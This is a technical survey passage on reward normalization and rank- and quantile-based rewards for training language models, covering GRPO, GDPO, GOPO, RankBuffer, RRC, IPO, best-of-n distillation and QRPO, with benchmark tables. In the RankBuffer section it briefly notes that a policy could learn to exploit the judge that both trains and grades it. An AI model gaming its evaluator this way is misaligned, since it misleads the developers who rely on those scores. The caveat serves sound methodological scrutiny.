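A similar problem arises when developers combine rewards for different properties, such as a correct answer, a required format and a limit on length. They usually add up the rewards for each response and normalize the sums. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards distinctions between responses.

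In the simplest case, a group has two responses, each scored by two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The second pair is twice the first, and dividing by the spread removes that factor, so GRPO's advantages are −1 and 1 in both cases. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. It then normalizes over the whole batch to keep the updates from growing with the number of rewards.

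Dropping the division also separates these two cases. It can't separate two responses to the same prompt with equal totals, as this group of four shows:

| Response | Format | Correct | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

(The last column omits the batch normalization.)

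Summing the rewards first treats the correct answer in the wrong format the same as the wrong answers in the right format. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a similar method to image captions, points out that adding rewards makes any two combinations with the same weighted sum indistinguishable.

Separate normalization ranks the correct response first here, but only because correct answers are rarer in this group than well-formatted ones. If two responses had been correct and only one well formatted, the format would have counted for more. The distinction that GDPO keeps therefore depends partly on the other responses in the group. GDPO also loses some distinctions, because two 0/1 rewards cancel after normalization when one is 1 exactly where the other is 0. This happens in one of the paper's examples, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, although the paper claims non-zero advantages for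 it.

Normalizing each reward separately also keeps rewards with a wider spread from having extra influence on the sum. In GDPO, shifting or rescaling a reward doesn't change its normalized value, so the developer's weights apply to rewards on a common scale within each group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for format ranged from 0 to 1. The results are averages over five runs.

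| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, plausibly because format affected the reward much less than correctness did. When the responses in a group are equally correct, the division enlarges the reward differences due to format. The division that makes GRPO train on noise can therefore also help it learn from small but real differences in reward.

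GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model (40.9% accuracy compared with 39.2%). On mathematics with a length limit, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO did better than one trained with GRPO on AIME, a hard competition (53.1% compared with 50.2%), but slightly worse on two of the other four tests. The GDPO model exceeded the length limit less often on all five.

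## What happens when reinforcement learning sees only ranks?

GRPO removes the level and the unit of a group's rewards but keeps the ratios between the gaps. Replacing the rewards with their ranks removes those ratios too, so training uses only the order of the rewards. Researchers in evolutionary search adopted ranks years before anyone trained language models on human preferences.

### Ranks in evolutionary search

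An evolution strategy searches for points where a function, called the fitness, is high, using the function's values but not its derivatives. It keeps a probability distribution over points, samples from it, and shifts it towards the fitter samples. Natural evolution strategies estimate the direction of this shift by averaging each point's fitness times the gradient of its log-probability. This is the policy gradient with fitness in place of the reward.

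*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains that when raw fitness fluctuates wildly, a few extreme values dominate the gradient, and the search can settle too early or become numerically unstable. Fitness shaping addresses this by giving each point a weight that depends only on its rank, so the best point gets the same weight whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

When the search uses only ranks, no increasing transformation of the fitness can affect it, as *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) points out. The method also requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, so that changing the weights doesn't effectively change the learning rate. The paper reports that the exact weights mattered little in practice, and that weights that were linear in rank worked. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* instead gave the bottom half of the points zero weight. *Bridging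 Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) still lists ranks as a common choice, along with subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is GRPO's formula.

In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011), Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues derived a general family of such methods from the principle that a search should depend on as few arbitrary choices as possible. A point's weight depends on its quantile under the current search distribution, which stays fixed as the reference during each step. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) proves a guarantee for the case where points in the best fraction q get a weight of 1/q and all others get zero. If the average weight under the new distribution exceeds 1, more than a fraction q of the new points must be at least as good as the old cut-off, so the cut-off for the best fraction q can't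 get worse. The average fitness can still get worse, because the theorem doesn't limit how bad the remaining points become.

### GOPO as a contest with a frozen copy

Choi and colleagues used ranks in GRPO with a method called group ordinal policy optimization (GOPO). The best response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. In a group of eight, the top four advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, and the bottom four are the negatives of these values.

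The quantity that GOPO increases on average turns out to be a win rate. Let w be the number of other responses in the group that y outscores, so that w is G − 1 for the best response and 0 for the worst. GOPO's advantage is then

A = 4 · ( w/(G−1) − ½ ).

The other responses are independent draws from the same policy. The average of w/(G−1), for a given y, is therefore the probability F(y) that y outscores a fresh response from that policy, counting a tie as half. Averaged over everything the policy might write, the update is

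average of 4 · ( F(y) − ½ ) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The ½ is a constant baseline, so it does not affect the average update. Suppose we freeze a copy of the current policy, sample a response from the original and one from the copy, and use the reward model to pick the better one. The original's win rate is the sum of π(y|x) · F(y) over all responses. Since F depends only on the frozen copy, the gradient of this sum is the average of F(y) · ∇ log π(y|x). GOPO's average update is therefore four times the gradient of the win rate against the frozen copy. The copy must stay frozen during the step because a policy's win rate against itself is always one half. After the step, the new policy is copied and frozen for the next comparison.

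This result holds for any group size. In groups of two, GRPO already uses only the order of the rewards, so GOPO is equivalent to GRPO with doubled advantages.

In the three-response example, the base policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their values of F are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9. Their average advantages are −1, 0.6 and 1.6, whether C's reward is 3 or 10. When the advantage was the reward minus the mean reward, raising C's reward from 3 to 10 changed B's advantage from slightly positive to negative.

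Ranks still imply a distance between two responses, but it depends on how many of the policy's own responses fall between them. At the start of training, moving probability from A to B is worth 1.6, and moving it from B to C is worth 1.0. Under the original rewards, the second move is worth twice as much as the first, and under the stretched rewards it is worth nine times as much. The rank distances also change during training. Once the policy returns A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, the first move is worth 0.8 and the second 1.8.

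A policy whose responses to each prompt are unrestricted still ends up returning C. But when only some policies are available, a series of policies that each beat the previous one can lead back to the start. Suppose three policies each choose evenly among three responses, with rewards of 2, 4 and 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often. If there are no ties at the cut-off, the theorem about the best fraction q rules out such a cycle for its all-or-nothing weights, but evenly spaced ranks have no such guarantee.

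When rewards are only 0 or 1, using ranks removes the effect that GRPO's division by the standard deviation has on how prompts are weighted. If tied responses share their average rank, a correct response's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 2G/(G−1), however many responses are correct. The resulting advantages are twice the leave-one-out advantages, so the method maximizes the success probability itself instead of the arcsine function that GRPO maximizes.

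Ranks can also supplement a checker. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) adds a bounded, rank-based correction to each response's right-or-wrong score, so a group in which every answer is correct can still contribute to training. On tasks without a checker, the paper uses ranks as the main reward to protect training from shifts in a reward model's scores, although GRPO already removes any shift common to the whole group.

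### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following. Each training step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Both methods used the same learned rewards, so they differed only in how they turned scores into advantages. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from models trained with each method for the same number of steps. It judged helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, and the response that won on most criteria won the comparison.

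GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62% across checkpoints and sampling temperatures. Averaging the reported figures for each model and task gives a modest lead:

| Model | Summaries, average (range) | Chat, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55% (51–62%) | 51% (47–57%) |
| 4 billion | 53% (46–60%) | 53% (47–60%) |
| 8 billion | 57% (52–61%) | 53% (46–59%) |

Some of the variation is probably noise. At a temperature of 0.5, the largest model's win rate on chat was 54%, 46% and 56% at three successive checkpoints. These figures don't support the paper's statement that GOPO is guaranteed at least a tie whenever training stops.

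GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps. On summaries, it needed 250 of 500 steps with the smallest model and 100 of 200 with the largest. On chat, it needed 125 of 200 with the largest model. In GPT-5's comparisons, responses from these earlier GOPO checkpoints beat those from the final GRPO policy 50% to 53% of the time, so the two were about equally good. With GOPO, the smallest model also reached higher scores earlier in training on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow explicit instructions.

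### Better directions or bigger steps?

GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's. GRPO's have a mean square of exactly 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The mean square of GOPO's is

4(G+1) / (3(G−1)),

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. Taking the square root, a typical advantage is 1.31 times as large. If a group's rewards happen to be evenly spaced, this factor is the only difference between the two methods.

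Choi and colleagues derive the formula and present the larger gradients as an explanation for GOPO's faster training. But their theorem concerns the random part of the gradient, which averages out over many samples, and the useful part grows less. If rewards follow a normal distribution and each response's log-probability moves in proportion to its advantage, then with groups of eight, the average reward initially rises about 25% faster under GOPO than under GRPO. Raising GRPO's learning rate would produce the same initial speedup.

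Multiplying all advantages by 1.31 also weakens the KL penalty as much as dividing β by 1.31 would. Optimizers that adapt their step size can't restore the balance between the advantages and the penalty. The paper reports that the KL divergence grew faster under GOPO. It compared the two methods after equal numbers of steps, when GOPO had moved further from the base policy. For the larger models, it chose the training length based on GOPO's divergence alone.

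A uniform speed-up of 1.31 would cut the steps needed to 76%, not half. The larger advantages may therefore explain only part of GOPO's lead, although a weaker penalty could add to that lead by letting the reward rise further before levelling off.

Developers could separate the two effects by multiplying GOPO's advantages by 0.76 in groups of eight, which would bring their mean square down to 1, and leaving every other setting unchanged. Any remaining lead would come from how the method distributes weight among the responses. The restriction on weights in natural evolution strategies serves the same purpose. Plotting GPT-5's verdicts against KL divergence instead of training steps would also show whether GOPO produces better responses at the same distance from the base policy.

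### Do reward gaps carry information?

Even with matched step sizes, using ranks instead of rewards can produce opposite updates for the same response. Suppose seven of eight responses have rewards between 0 and 0.06, spaced 0.01 apart, and the eighth has a reward of 5. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others about −0.4. GOPO gives the eighth 2 and the runner-up 1.43, although under the Bradley–Terry model only 51.5% of annotators would prefer the runner-up to the worst response. GRPO also inflates small gaps when all the rewards in a group are close together, but GOPO does so even when one response clearly stands out.

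If the reward of 5 is an error, it does less damage under GOPO, which uses ranks. The eighth response accounts for 29% of the sum of squared advantages under GOPO, compared with 88% under GRPO. Which method is better depends on whether large gaps between rewards are more often real or mistaken.

Sun and colleagues provide the main theoretical argument for relying on order. They propose that reward models should aim for order consistency, which means giving the truly better of two responses the higher reward. Assuming that annotators choose correctly more often as the true gap widens, they show that if annotators are reliable on most pairs, a reward model that agrees with nearly all annotations also orders most pairs correctly. The reward model therefore doesn't have to be a Bradley–Terry model. They also train ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response won its comparison from that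 response alone, and use the predicted log-odds as the reward. Gaps between these rewards no longer have their Bradley–Terry meaning, which strengthens the case for using only their order.

The argument holds for best-of-n but doesn't show that evenly spaced advantages are better for training. Its assumption about annotators is also a reason against even spacing, because annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs of nearly equal responses, and GOPO gives the order of those pairs as much weight as the order of very unequal ones.

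Sun and colleagues also show why large reward gaps are hard to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small error in the predicted preference probability p produces an error in the reward gap that is about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large. If annotators split evenly and the model predicts 51%, the gap is off by only 0.04. If 99% of annotators prefer one response and the model predicts 99.9%, the gap is too large by 2.3. The model can therefore estimate the size of a small gap fairly reliably and still rank the two responses wrongly. When the gap is large, the ranking is reliable but the size is not. GRPO relies too much on the exact sizes of large gaps, and GOPO gives too much weight to the order of responses with nearly equal rewards.

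By contrast, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, require a reward both to preserve the order of responses and to differ between responses in proportion to their difference in quality. They argue that without this proportionality, training treats every preference as equally informative. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) similarly criticizes the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models for treating all pairs alike, however much the responses differ in quality.

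There is little direct evidence on whether reward gaps are calibrated, meaning that annotators pick the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the gap. To test this, researchers would need many new judgements of each pair of responses, preferably pairs written by the policy during training. Choi and colleagues describe reward sizes as poorly calibrated but don't measure their calibration.

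*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured its reward model's expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The paper grouped these ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

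| Model (32 billion parameters) | Correct level | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5 | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on preferences and quality levels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

Calibration improved considerably when annotators said how good the responses were, not just which was better. But these figures concern the quality levels of single responses, and the table doesn't include a Bradley–Terry reward model. They show that training data can make scores more meaningful, but they don't show that the gaps between an ordinary reward model's scores are meaningless.

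The same paper also used quality levels to set margins in the Bradley–Terry loss. With a mixture of role-play and general data, the reward model's top choice was a good response 53.4% of the time with margins and 51.2% without. Information about how much responses differ in quality can therefore improve the reward model's ordering too, so discarding it before training the reward model can hurt even ordinal methods.

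### Rankings from a generative judge

The case for ranks is stronger when the reward comes from a generative reward model, a language model that compares two responses and writes which one is better. Developers usually turn this answer into a number by taking the probability that the model assigns to it. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that these probabilities often collapse if the model reasons before answering, which leaves little information about how much better one response is.

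When a generative and an ordinary reward model were trained on the same comparisons, the generative model ranked pairs much better, but this hardly helped in reinforcement learning. Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) addresses this by using only the generative model's verdicts on pairs. In the first version, a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. The second version counts its wins over a fixed set of responses from a reference policy, called anchors. The model can vote several times on each pair, and a further step resolves circular preferences in the first version.

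Counting wins doesn't fully meet the paper's requirement on gaps. If the judge's preferences within a group are consistent, the win counts are evenly spaced from 0 to G − 1, and after normalization they equal GOPO's advantages up to a constant factor. Anchors preserve more, because the reward gap between two answers depends on how many reference responses lie between them, though two answers with none between them get the same reward. Majority voting also discards size, since a vote of 5 to 3 counts as much as one of 8 to 0.

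The researchers tested RRC by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. These results are for reward models of the same size and a policy that reasons before it answers:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| Generative, probability | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Generative, wins over anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
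| Generative, wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% |

The probability method compares each response with only one other, the policy's own most likely answer, while RRC bases each reward on several comparisons. Some of the gain may come from the extra comparisons rather than from discarding probabilities. Averaging the probabilities over the same comparisons would have tested this. Extra votes didn't always help. For a policy that answers without reasoning, eight votes lowered the anchor version's AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2% to 34.8%.

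Using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only when there are few anchors. Comparing eight responses with each other takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64.

*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the amount of judging needed by reusing earlier verdicts. For each prompt, it keeps a list of previously judged responses, ordered from worst to best. A language model judge places each new response between two neighbours on this list, then ranks new responses against each other only if they fall into the same interval. The method adds new responses where the list is too short or too coarse and drops entries that are no longer useful. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, and GRPO normalizes them together with a reward for following the required format. RankBuffer therefore avoids the larger advantages that complicate GOPO's results.

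The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps with groups of eight responses. The other methods shown here used the same judge to score each response separately.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench v2 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 9.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 |
| GRPO | 72.7 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 65.4 |
| DAPO | 74.2 | 26.6 | 46.8 | 66.1 |
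| RankBuffer | 82.8 | 30.2 | 48.8 | 67.3 |

RankBuffer's average was 3.8 points above DAPO's, and more than half of this lead came from AlpacaEval 2. It scored nearly as well as the within-group version of RRC while using less than half as many judge tokens. The paper attributes the advantage over separate scoring partly to clustered scores, which leave GRPO with little to distinguish the responses in a group. However, RankBuffer's judge also reads other responses while it ranks, and the paper finds that the content of the anchors matters. Better judgements may therefore explain the gain just as well as the conversion to ranks. Training on ranks computed from the separate scores would isolate the effect of the conversion.

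The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded all four benchmarks. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's preferences would also score well on the benchmarks, so people or an independent judge need to confirm the results.

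## What changes when a reward is replaced by its quantile?

GOPO ranks each response against others from the current policy, so a response loses value as the policy improves. A response's quantile u is the share of the base policy's responses that it outscores, with a tie counting as half. Using u as the reward keeps the standard fixed throughout training, so A, B and C in the three-response example keep their starting values of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9.

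Like best-of-n, the quantile reward u depends only on the order of the original rewards, so no offset, change of scale or other strictly increasing transformation of them affects it. If the original rewards are continuous, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy for every prompt. This holds even for a prompt whose responses barely differ in reward, so the quantile, like GRPO, enlarges small gaps.

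The fixed range gives β a more stable meaning than with raw rewards. With u as the reward, the odds of the best response against the worst can grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) calls u the calibrated reward. It plots the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against the responses' ranks, and calls the reward model miscalibrated because the points don't lie on a straight line. Calibration in this sense is different from correctly predicting how often annotators prefer one response to another. A Bradley–Terry model that predicted every such frequency correctly would still fail the test unless its rewards happened to be evenly spread.

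### Estimating the quantile

Nobody can list all the responses a language model might write, so developers estimate a response's quantile from a sample. They draw K responses to the same prompt from the base policy, score them, and calculate the fraction that the new response outscores. The standard error of this estimate is √(u(1−u)/K), where u is the true quantile, or 0.05 for a median response when K is 100. Balashankar and colleagues also bound the largest error over all responses to a prompt, which stays below 0.14 with 95% probability when K is 100. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.14 changes a response's weight in the optimal policy by a factor of about four.

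The estimate is least useful for very good responses. With K = 100, a response at the 99.9th percentile outscores the whole sample 90% of the time, and one at the 99th percentile does so 37% of the time. When both do, they get the same reward of 1. A larger K reduces this sampling error, but the exact quantiles differ by only 0.009, so even without the error, u would be only slightly higher for the better response.

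### Why IPO uses a bounded reward

The average of u over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the base policy. Each comparison counts as a full win for the response with the higher reward, even if the Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 51% of annotators would prefer it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces identity preference optimization (IPO), which rewards a response with the probability that an annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over responses from a fixed comparison policy. If that policy is the base policy and the Bradley–Terry model holds, A, B and C get rewards of 0.34, 0.54 and 0.84 in the running example, and 0.33, 0.52 and 0.90 after the stretch. IPO's reward therefore still depends on the sizes of the original rewards, but only slightly, because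 no probability can exceed 1.

IPO is a special case of a broader objective:

maximize: (average of Ψ(P(y beats y′))) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the comparison policy, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. IPO leaves the probability as it is. If Ψ is instead the log-odds, log(P/(1−P)), the Bradley–Terry model turns Ψ into r(x,y) − r(x,y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(x,y) minus a constant, which is the ordinary RLHF objective.

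The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds about as much reward as raising one from 99% to 99.6%. If annotators always prefer y to y′, the reward gap is infinite and the optimal policy never returns y′, however large β is. A small data set can produce this result by chance. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, making the observed preference 100%.

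Because IPO's reward is bounded, the KL penalty continues to constrain the policy. Suppose the base policy and the comparison policy each return y half the time and y′ the other half, and annotators always prefer y. The reward is then 0.75 for y and 0.25 for y′, so optimization multiplies the odds of y against y′ by e^(0.5/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider the problem worse for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model fits the comparisons imperfectly, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite, which helps keep the policy close to the base policy.

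IPO also trains directly on comparisons. Its loss pulls the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one towards a target, 1/(2β) above their value under the base policy, and penalizes overshooting. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this controls only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both can fall while the policy moves far from the base policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports this failure for a loss of the same form, where the lost probability tends to go to very long responses.

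### The designer has to choose a function

Replacing a reward with its quantile u discards the gaps between the reward model's scores, but KL-penalized training still depends on the gaps between rewards. If the reward is u, moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.1, as does moving from the 90th to the 100th. If the reward is log u, the lower step adds 0.69 and the upper one adds 0.11. Both rewards put the responses in the same order but lead to different optimal policies. The order doesn't determine which reward to use, so the designer has to choose the gaps that the reward model would otherwise have set.

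In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for evaluating a policy from preference data. When there is one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the response is preferred. It must also weight prompts, responses and opposing responses by how often they occur. They prove that only averages of h(P(y beats y′)) meet both conditions, where h can be any strictly increasing function. The conditions don't determine h or the opponent, so the designer still has to choose them.

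If every comparison is decided outright and ties are negligible, P is always 0 or 1. Every choice of h then gives the plain win rate, up to scale and a constant, so the theorem supports u over log u. The theorem requires the score against a mixture of opponents to equal the average of the scores against each, and log u violates this because it takes the logarithm after averaging over opponents. But this requirement is a value judgment, and someone who mainly wants to avoid bad responses has reason to reject it.

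Replacing a reward with its quantile may matter less in practice than in theory. Zhang and Ranganath found that performance was better predicted by how well training optimized its objective than by design choices that change the objective's solution.

### Two functions and the policies they produce

The KL-penalized optimum weights responses by exp(reward/β). Since u is uniform under the base policy, we can calculate the normalizing constant exactly.

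With u as the reward, the constant is the integral of e^(t/β) from 0 to 1, which is β(e^(1/β) − 1). The policy's responses then have quantiles with density

e^(u/β) / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) ).

With log u as the reward, exp(log u/β) is simply u^(1/β), whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + 1/β). The density is

(1 + 1/β) · u^(1/β).

This is the best-of-n density n·u^(n−1) with n = 1 + 1/β. A β of 0.1 gives best-of-11, and a β of 1 gives best-of-2.

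The table shows how many times as likely a response becomes at β = 0.1.

| Quantile u | Reward u | Reward log u (best-of-11) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |

The two policies treat good responses in almost the same way and differ mainly in how thoroughly they suppress bad ones. Their win rates are 90.0% and 91.7%, at divergences of 1.30 and 1.49 respectively. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) attributes the difference to the logarithm, which falls steeply near zero and so discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones.

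Language models produce discrete responses, so the match with best-of-n needs a correction for drawing the same response more than once. Sessa and colleagues derived the exact correction but found that it made little difference in practice.

### Best-of-n distillation

A developer can train a policy on this log-quantile reward so that a single response is about as good as the winner of n draws. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, maximize

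(n−1) · (average of log u) − KL(π‖π₀),

which is the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/(n−1), multiplied by n − 1. BoNBoN aims at the same policy without estimating quantiles, through its fixed target for the log-odds of the best response over the worst.

Taking the logarithm makes sampling errors worse for poor responses. If a response outscores none of the K samples, its estimated quantile is 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity, so an implementation needs a lower limit. Amini and colleagues also show that the logarithm of an estimated quantile is too low on average, though this bias vanishes as K grows. A large n also amplifies errors. If the estimate is 0.6 when the true quantile is 0.5, the response's weight is 1.7 times its correct value for n = 4 and 15 times for n = 16.

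Sessa and colleagues avoid large values of n by repeatedly distilling best-of-n with a small n, such as 2. Best-of-2 sampling from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4 sampling from the original policy, so four rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-16. After each round, the newly trained policy replaces the one that defines the quantiles, so the same reward can have a different quantile in the next round.

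BOND also combines two ways of training a policy toward the best-of-n distribution. Fine-tuning on the winners makes the policy cover everything best-of-n might return, while policy-gradient training on log u concentrates it on responses that best-of-n favors. On a summarization task with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two brought the policy close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures. It also raised the average log-quantile about as much as policy-gradient training alone, and more than fine-tuning alone.

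Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and plotted win rate and average reward against KL divergence. Among the fine-tuning methods, variational best-of-n produced half the points on the best trade-off curve in both plots. PPO on the raw reward produced 4% of them in one plot and 33% in the other. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than any trained policy. The same sentiment classifier defined the reward and measured success, so the experiment tests how well the methods optimize the reward rather than the quality of the reviews.

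### Training for a later selection step

Distillation assumes that users get a single response from the trained policy. If a developer will apply best-of-n afterwards, a different training reward is optimal. Suppose one policy always writes responses at the 70th percentile, while another writes half of its responses at the 20th percentile and half at the 95th. The table gives each policy's win rate against the base policy when the same selection rule applies to both.

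| Policy | One response | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always u = 0.7 | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| u = 0.2 or 0.95 | 57.5% | 76% | 62% |

The uneven policy wins more often under best-of-4 because its four responses almost always include an excellent one. Worst-of-4, which returns the lowest-scoring response, favors the steady policy.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformed reward, used in ordinary KL-penalized training, produces the best policy for any given selection rule. The reward for a response is the rate at which the win rate after selection rises with that response's probability. For best-of-n, the slope of this reward at quantile v is

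n² · F(v)^(n−1) · v^(n−1),

where F(v) is the share of the trained policy's responses with a quantile below v. Moving a response from just below v to just above it changes the result only if the policy's other n − 1 responses lie below v, which has probability F(v)^(n−1), and the base policy's winner lies at v, which has density n·v^(n−1). The remaining factor of n arises because any of the n draws could be the one that moved. With n = 1, the slope is constant and the optimal reward is u. With larger n, it is nearly flat for poor responses and steep near the top. For worst-of-n, the steep part is at the bottom.

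F depends on the policy that training will produce, so the reward and the policy have to be found together. Balashankar and colleagues do this numerically. They prove that, for continuous responses, the win rate and the divergence don't depend on the reward model or the base policy, so they can compare transformations without training a language model. Simple exponentials come close to the optimum, such as e^(10u) for best-of-4 and −e^(−10u) for worst-of-4. Both u and log u, which are nearly optimal for single responses, do worse.

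They then trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, with PPO and 100 base responses per prompt. With best-of-4 selection, the exponential reward raised the win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summaries, compared with the best existing method. With worst-of-4 selection, the gain was up to 5% on a harmlessness task. The existing methods included IPO, BOND, BoNBoN and PPO on the raw reward. They judged the responses with a bigger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

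Using u without transforming it further also improved the ordinary win rate at a given divergence on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and matched the best methods on summaries. Its trade-off between win rate and divergence was similar to GRPO's, so these results don't show that quantiles beat GRPO's normalization.

### Regression on single responses

Knowing the normalizing constant Z(x) exactly also makes a simpler training method possible. DPO and similar methods learn from pairs of responses because Z(x) is unknown and cancels only when they compare two responses to the same prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) estimates that calculating Z(x) would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards were normally distributed and β were 0.1, because a few extremely high rewards dominate the average of exp(r/β) and samples almost never include them.

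With the quantile reward, Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) can therefore minimize

( u − β·log Z − β·log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) )²

over single responses from any source. At β = 0.1, the target for log(π/π₀) is 10u − 7.70. A response at the very top should become ten times as likely, one at the 77th percentile should stay about the same, and a median response should fall to 7% of its former probability.

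Matrenok and colleagues estimated u from 1 to 20 base responses per prompt. With one base response, the estimate is 1 if the training response scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. This estimate is still useful because it is right on average, and a squared loss pulls the policy towards the average target. The logarithm of the estimate would not be right on average for log u, and in preliminary experiments log u did slightly worse than u.

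They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. REBEL fits differences in log-probability ratios to differences in raw reward, and SimPO is a preference method that corrects for response length. Each method had a budget of 225 training runs. The coding column gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode problems by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which began at 20.9%. The other columns give length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two chat data sets.

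| Method | Coding | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO | 32.7% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 26.1% | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| SimPO | 22.3% | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |

QRPO led clearly with Llama on UltraFeedback, but with Mistral it was level or nearly level with SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the coding result to information that DPO and SimPO lose when they turn rewards into preferences. However, QRPO also discards the sizes of the rewards, and REBEL, which keeps the gaps between rewards, did worse. QRPO's advantage over DPO may instead come from learning how many base responses a solution scores higher than, or from not needing pairs.

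Most of the best models for all four methods were trained with very weak penalties (β as low as 0.003). At that value, a training response that loses to its single reference response gets a target of about −328 for log(π/π₀), which no training run comes near. A bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy moves only if β isn't tiny. When β is this small, the result depends mostly on when training stops.

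### Win rates can run in a circle

When developers compare several policies against the same base policy, the average of u gives each policy a single number, so the policies can be ranked consistently. Direct contests between policies can form a cycle instead, as in the GOPO example. The three policies there have rewards of {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. Each has an average reward of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

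Which of them looks best then depends on the base policy. If it is {2, 4, 9}, the highest average u belongs to {3, 5, 7}. If it is {1, 6, 8}, the winner is {2, 4, 9}, and if it is {3, 5, 7}, the winner is {1, 6, 8}. The reward model ranks all nine responses in a single order, so the winner changes entirely because wins are counted without regard to their size.

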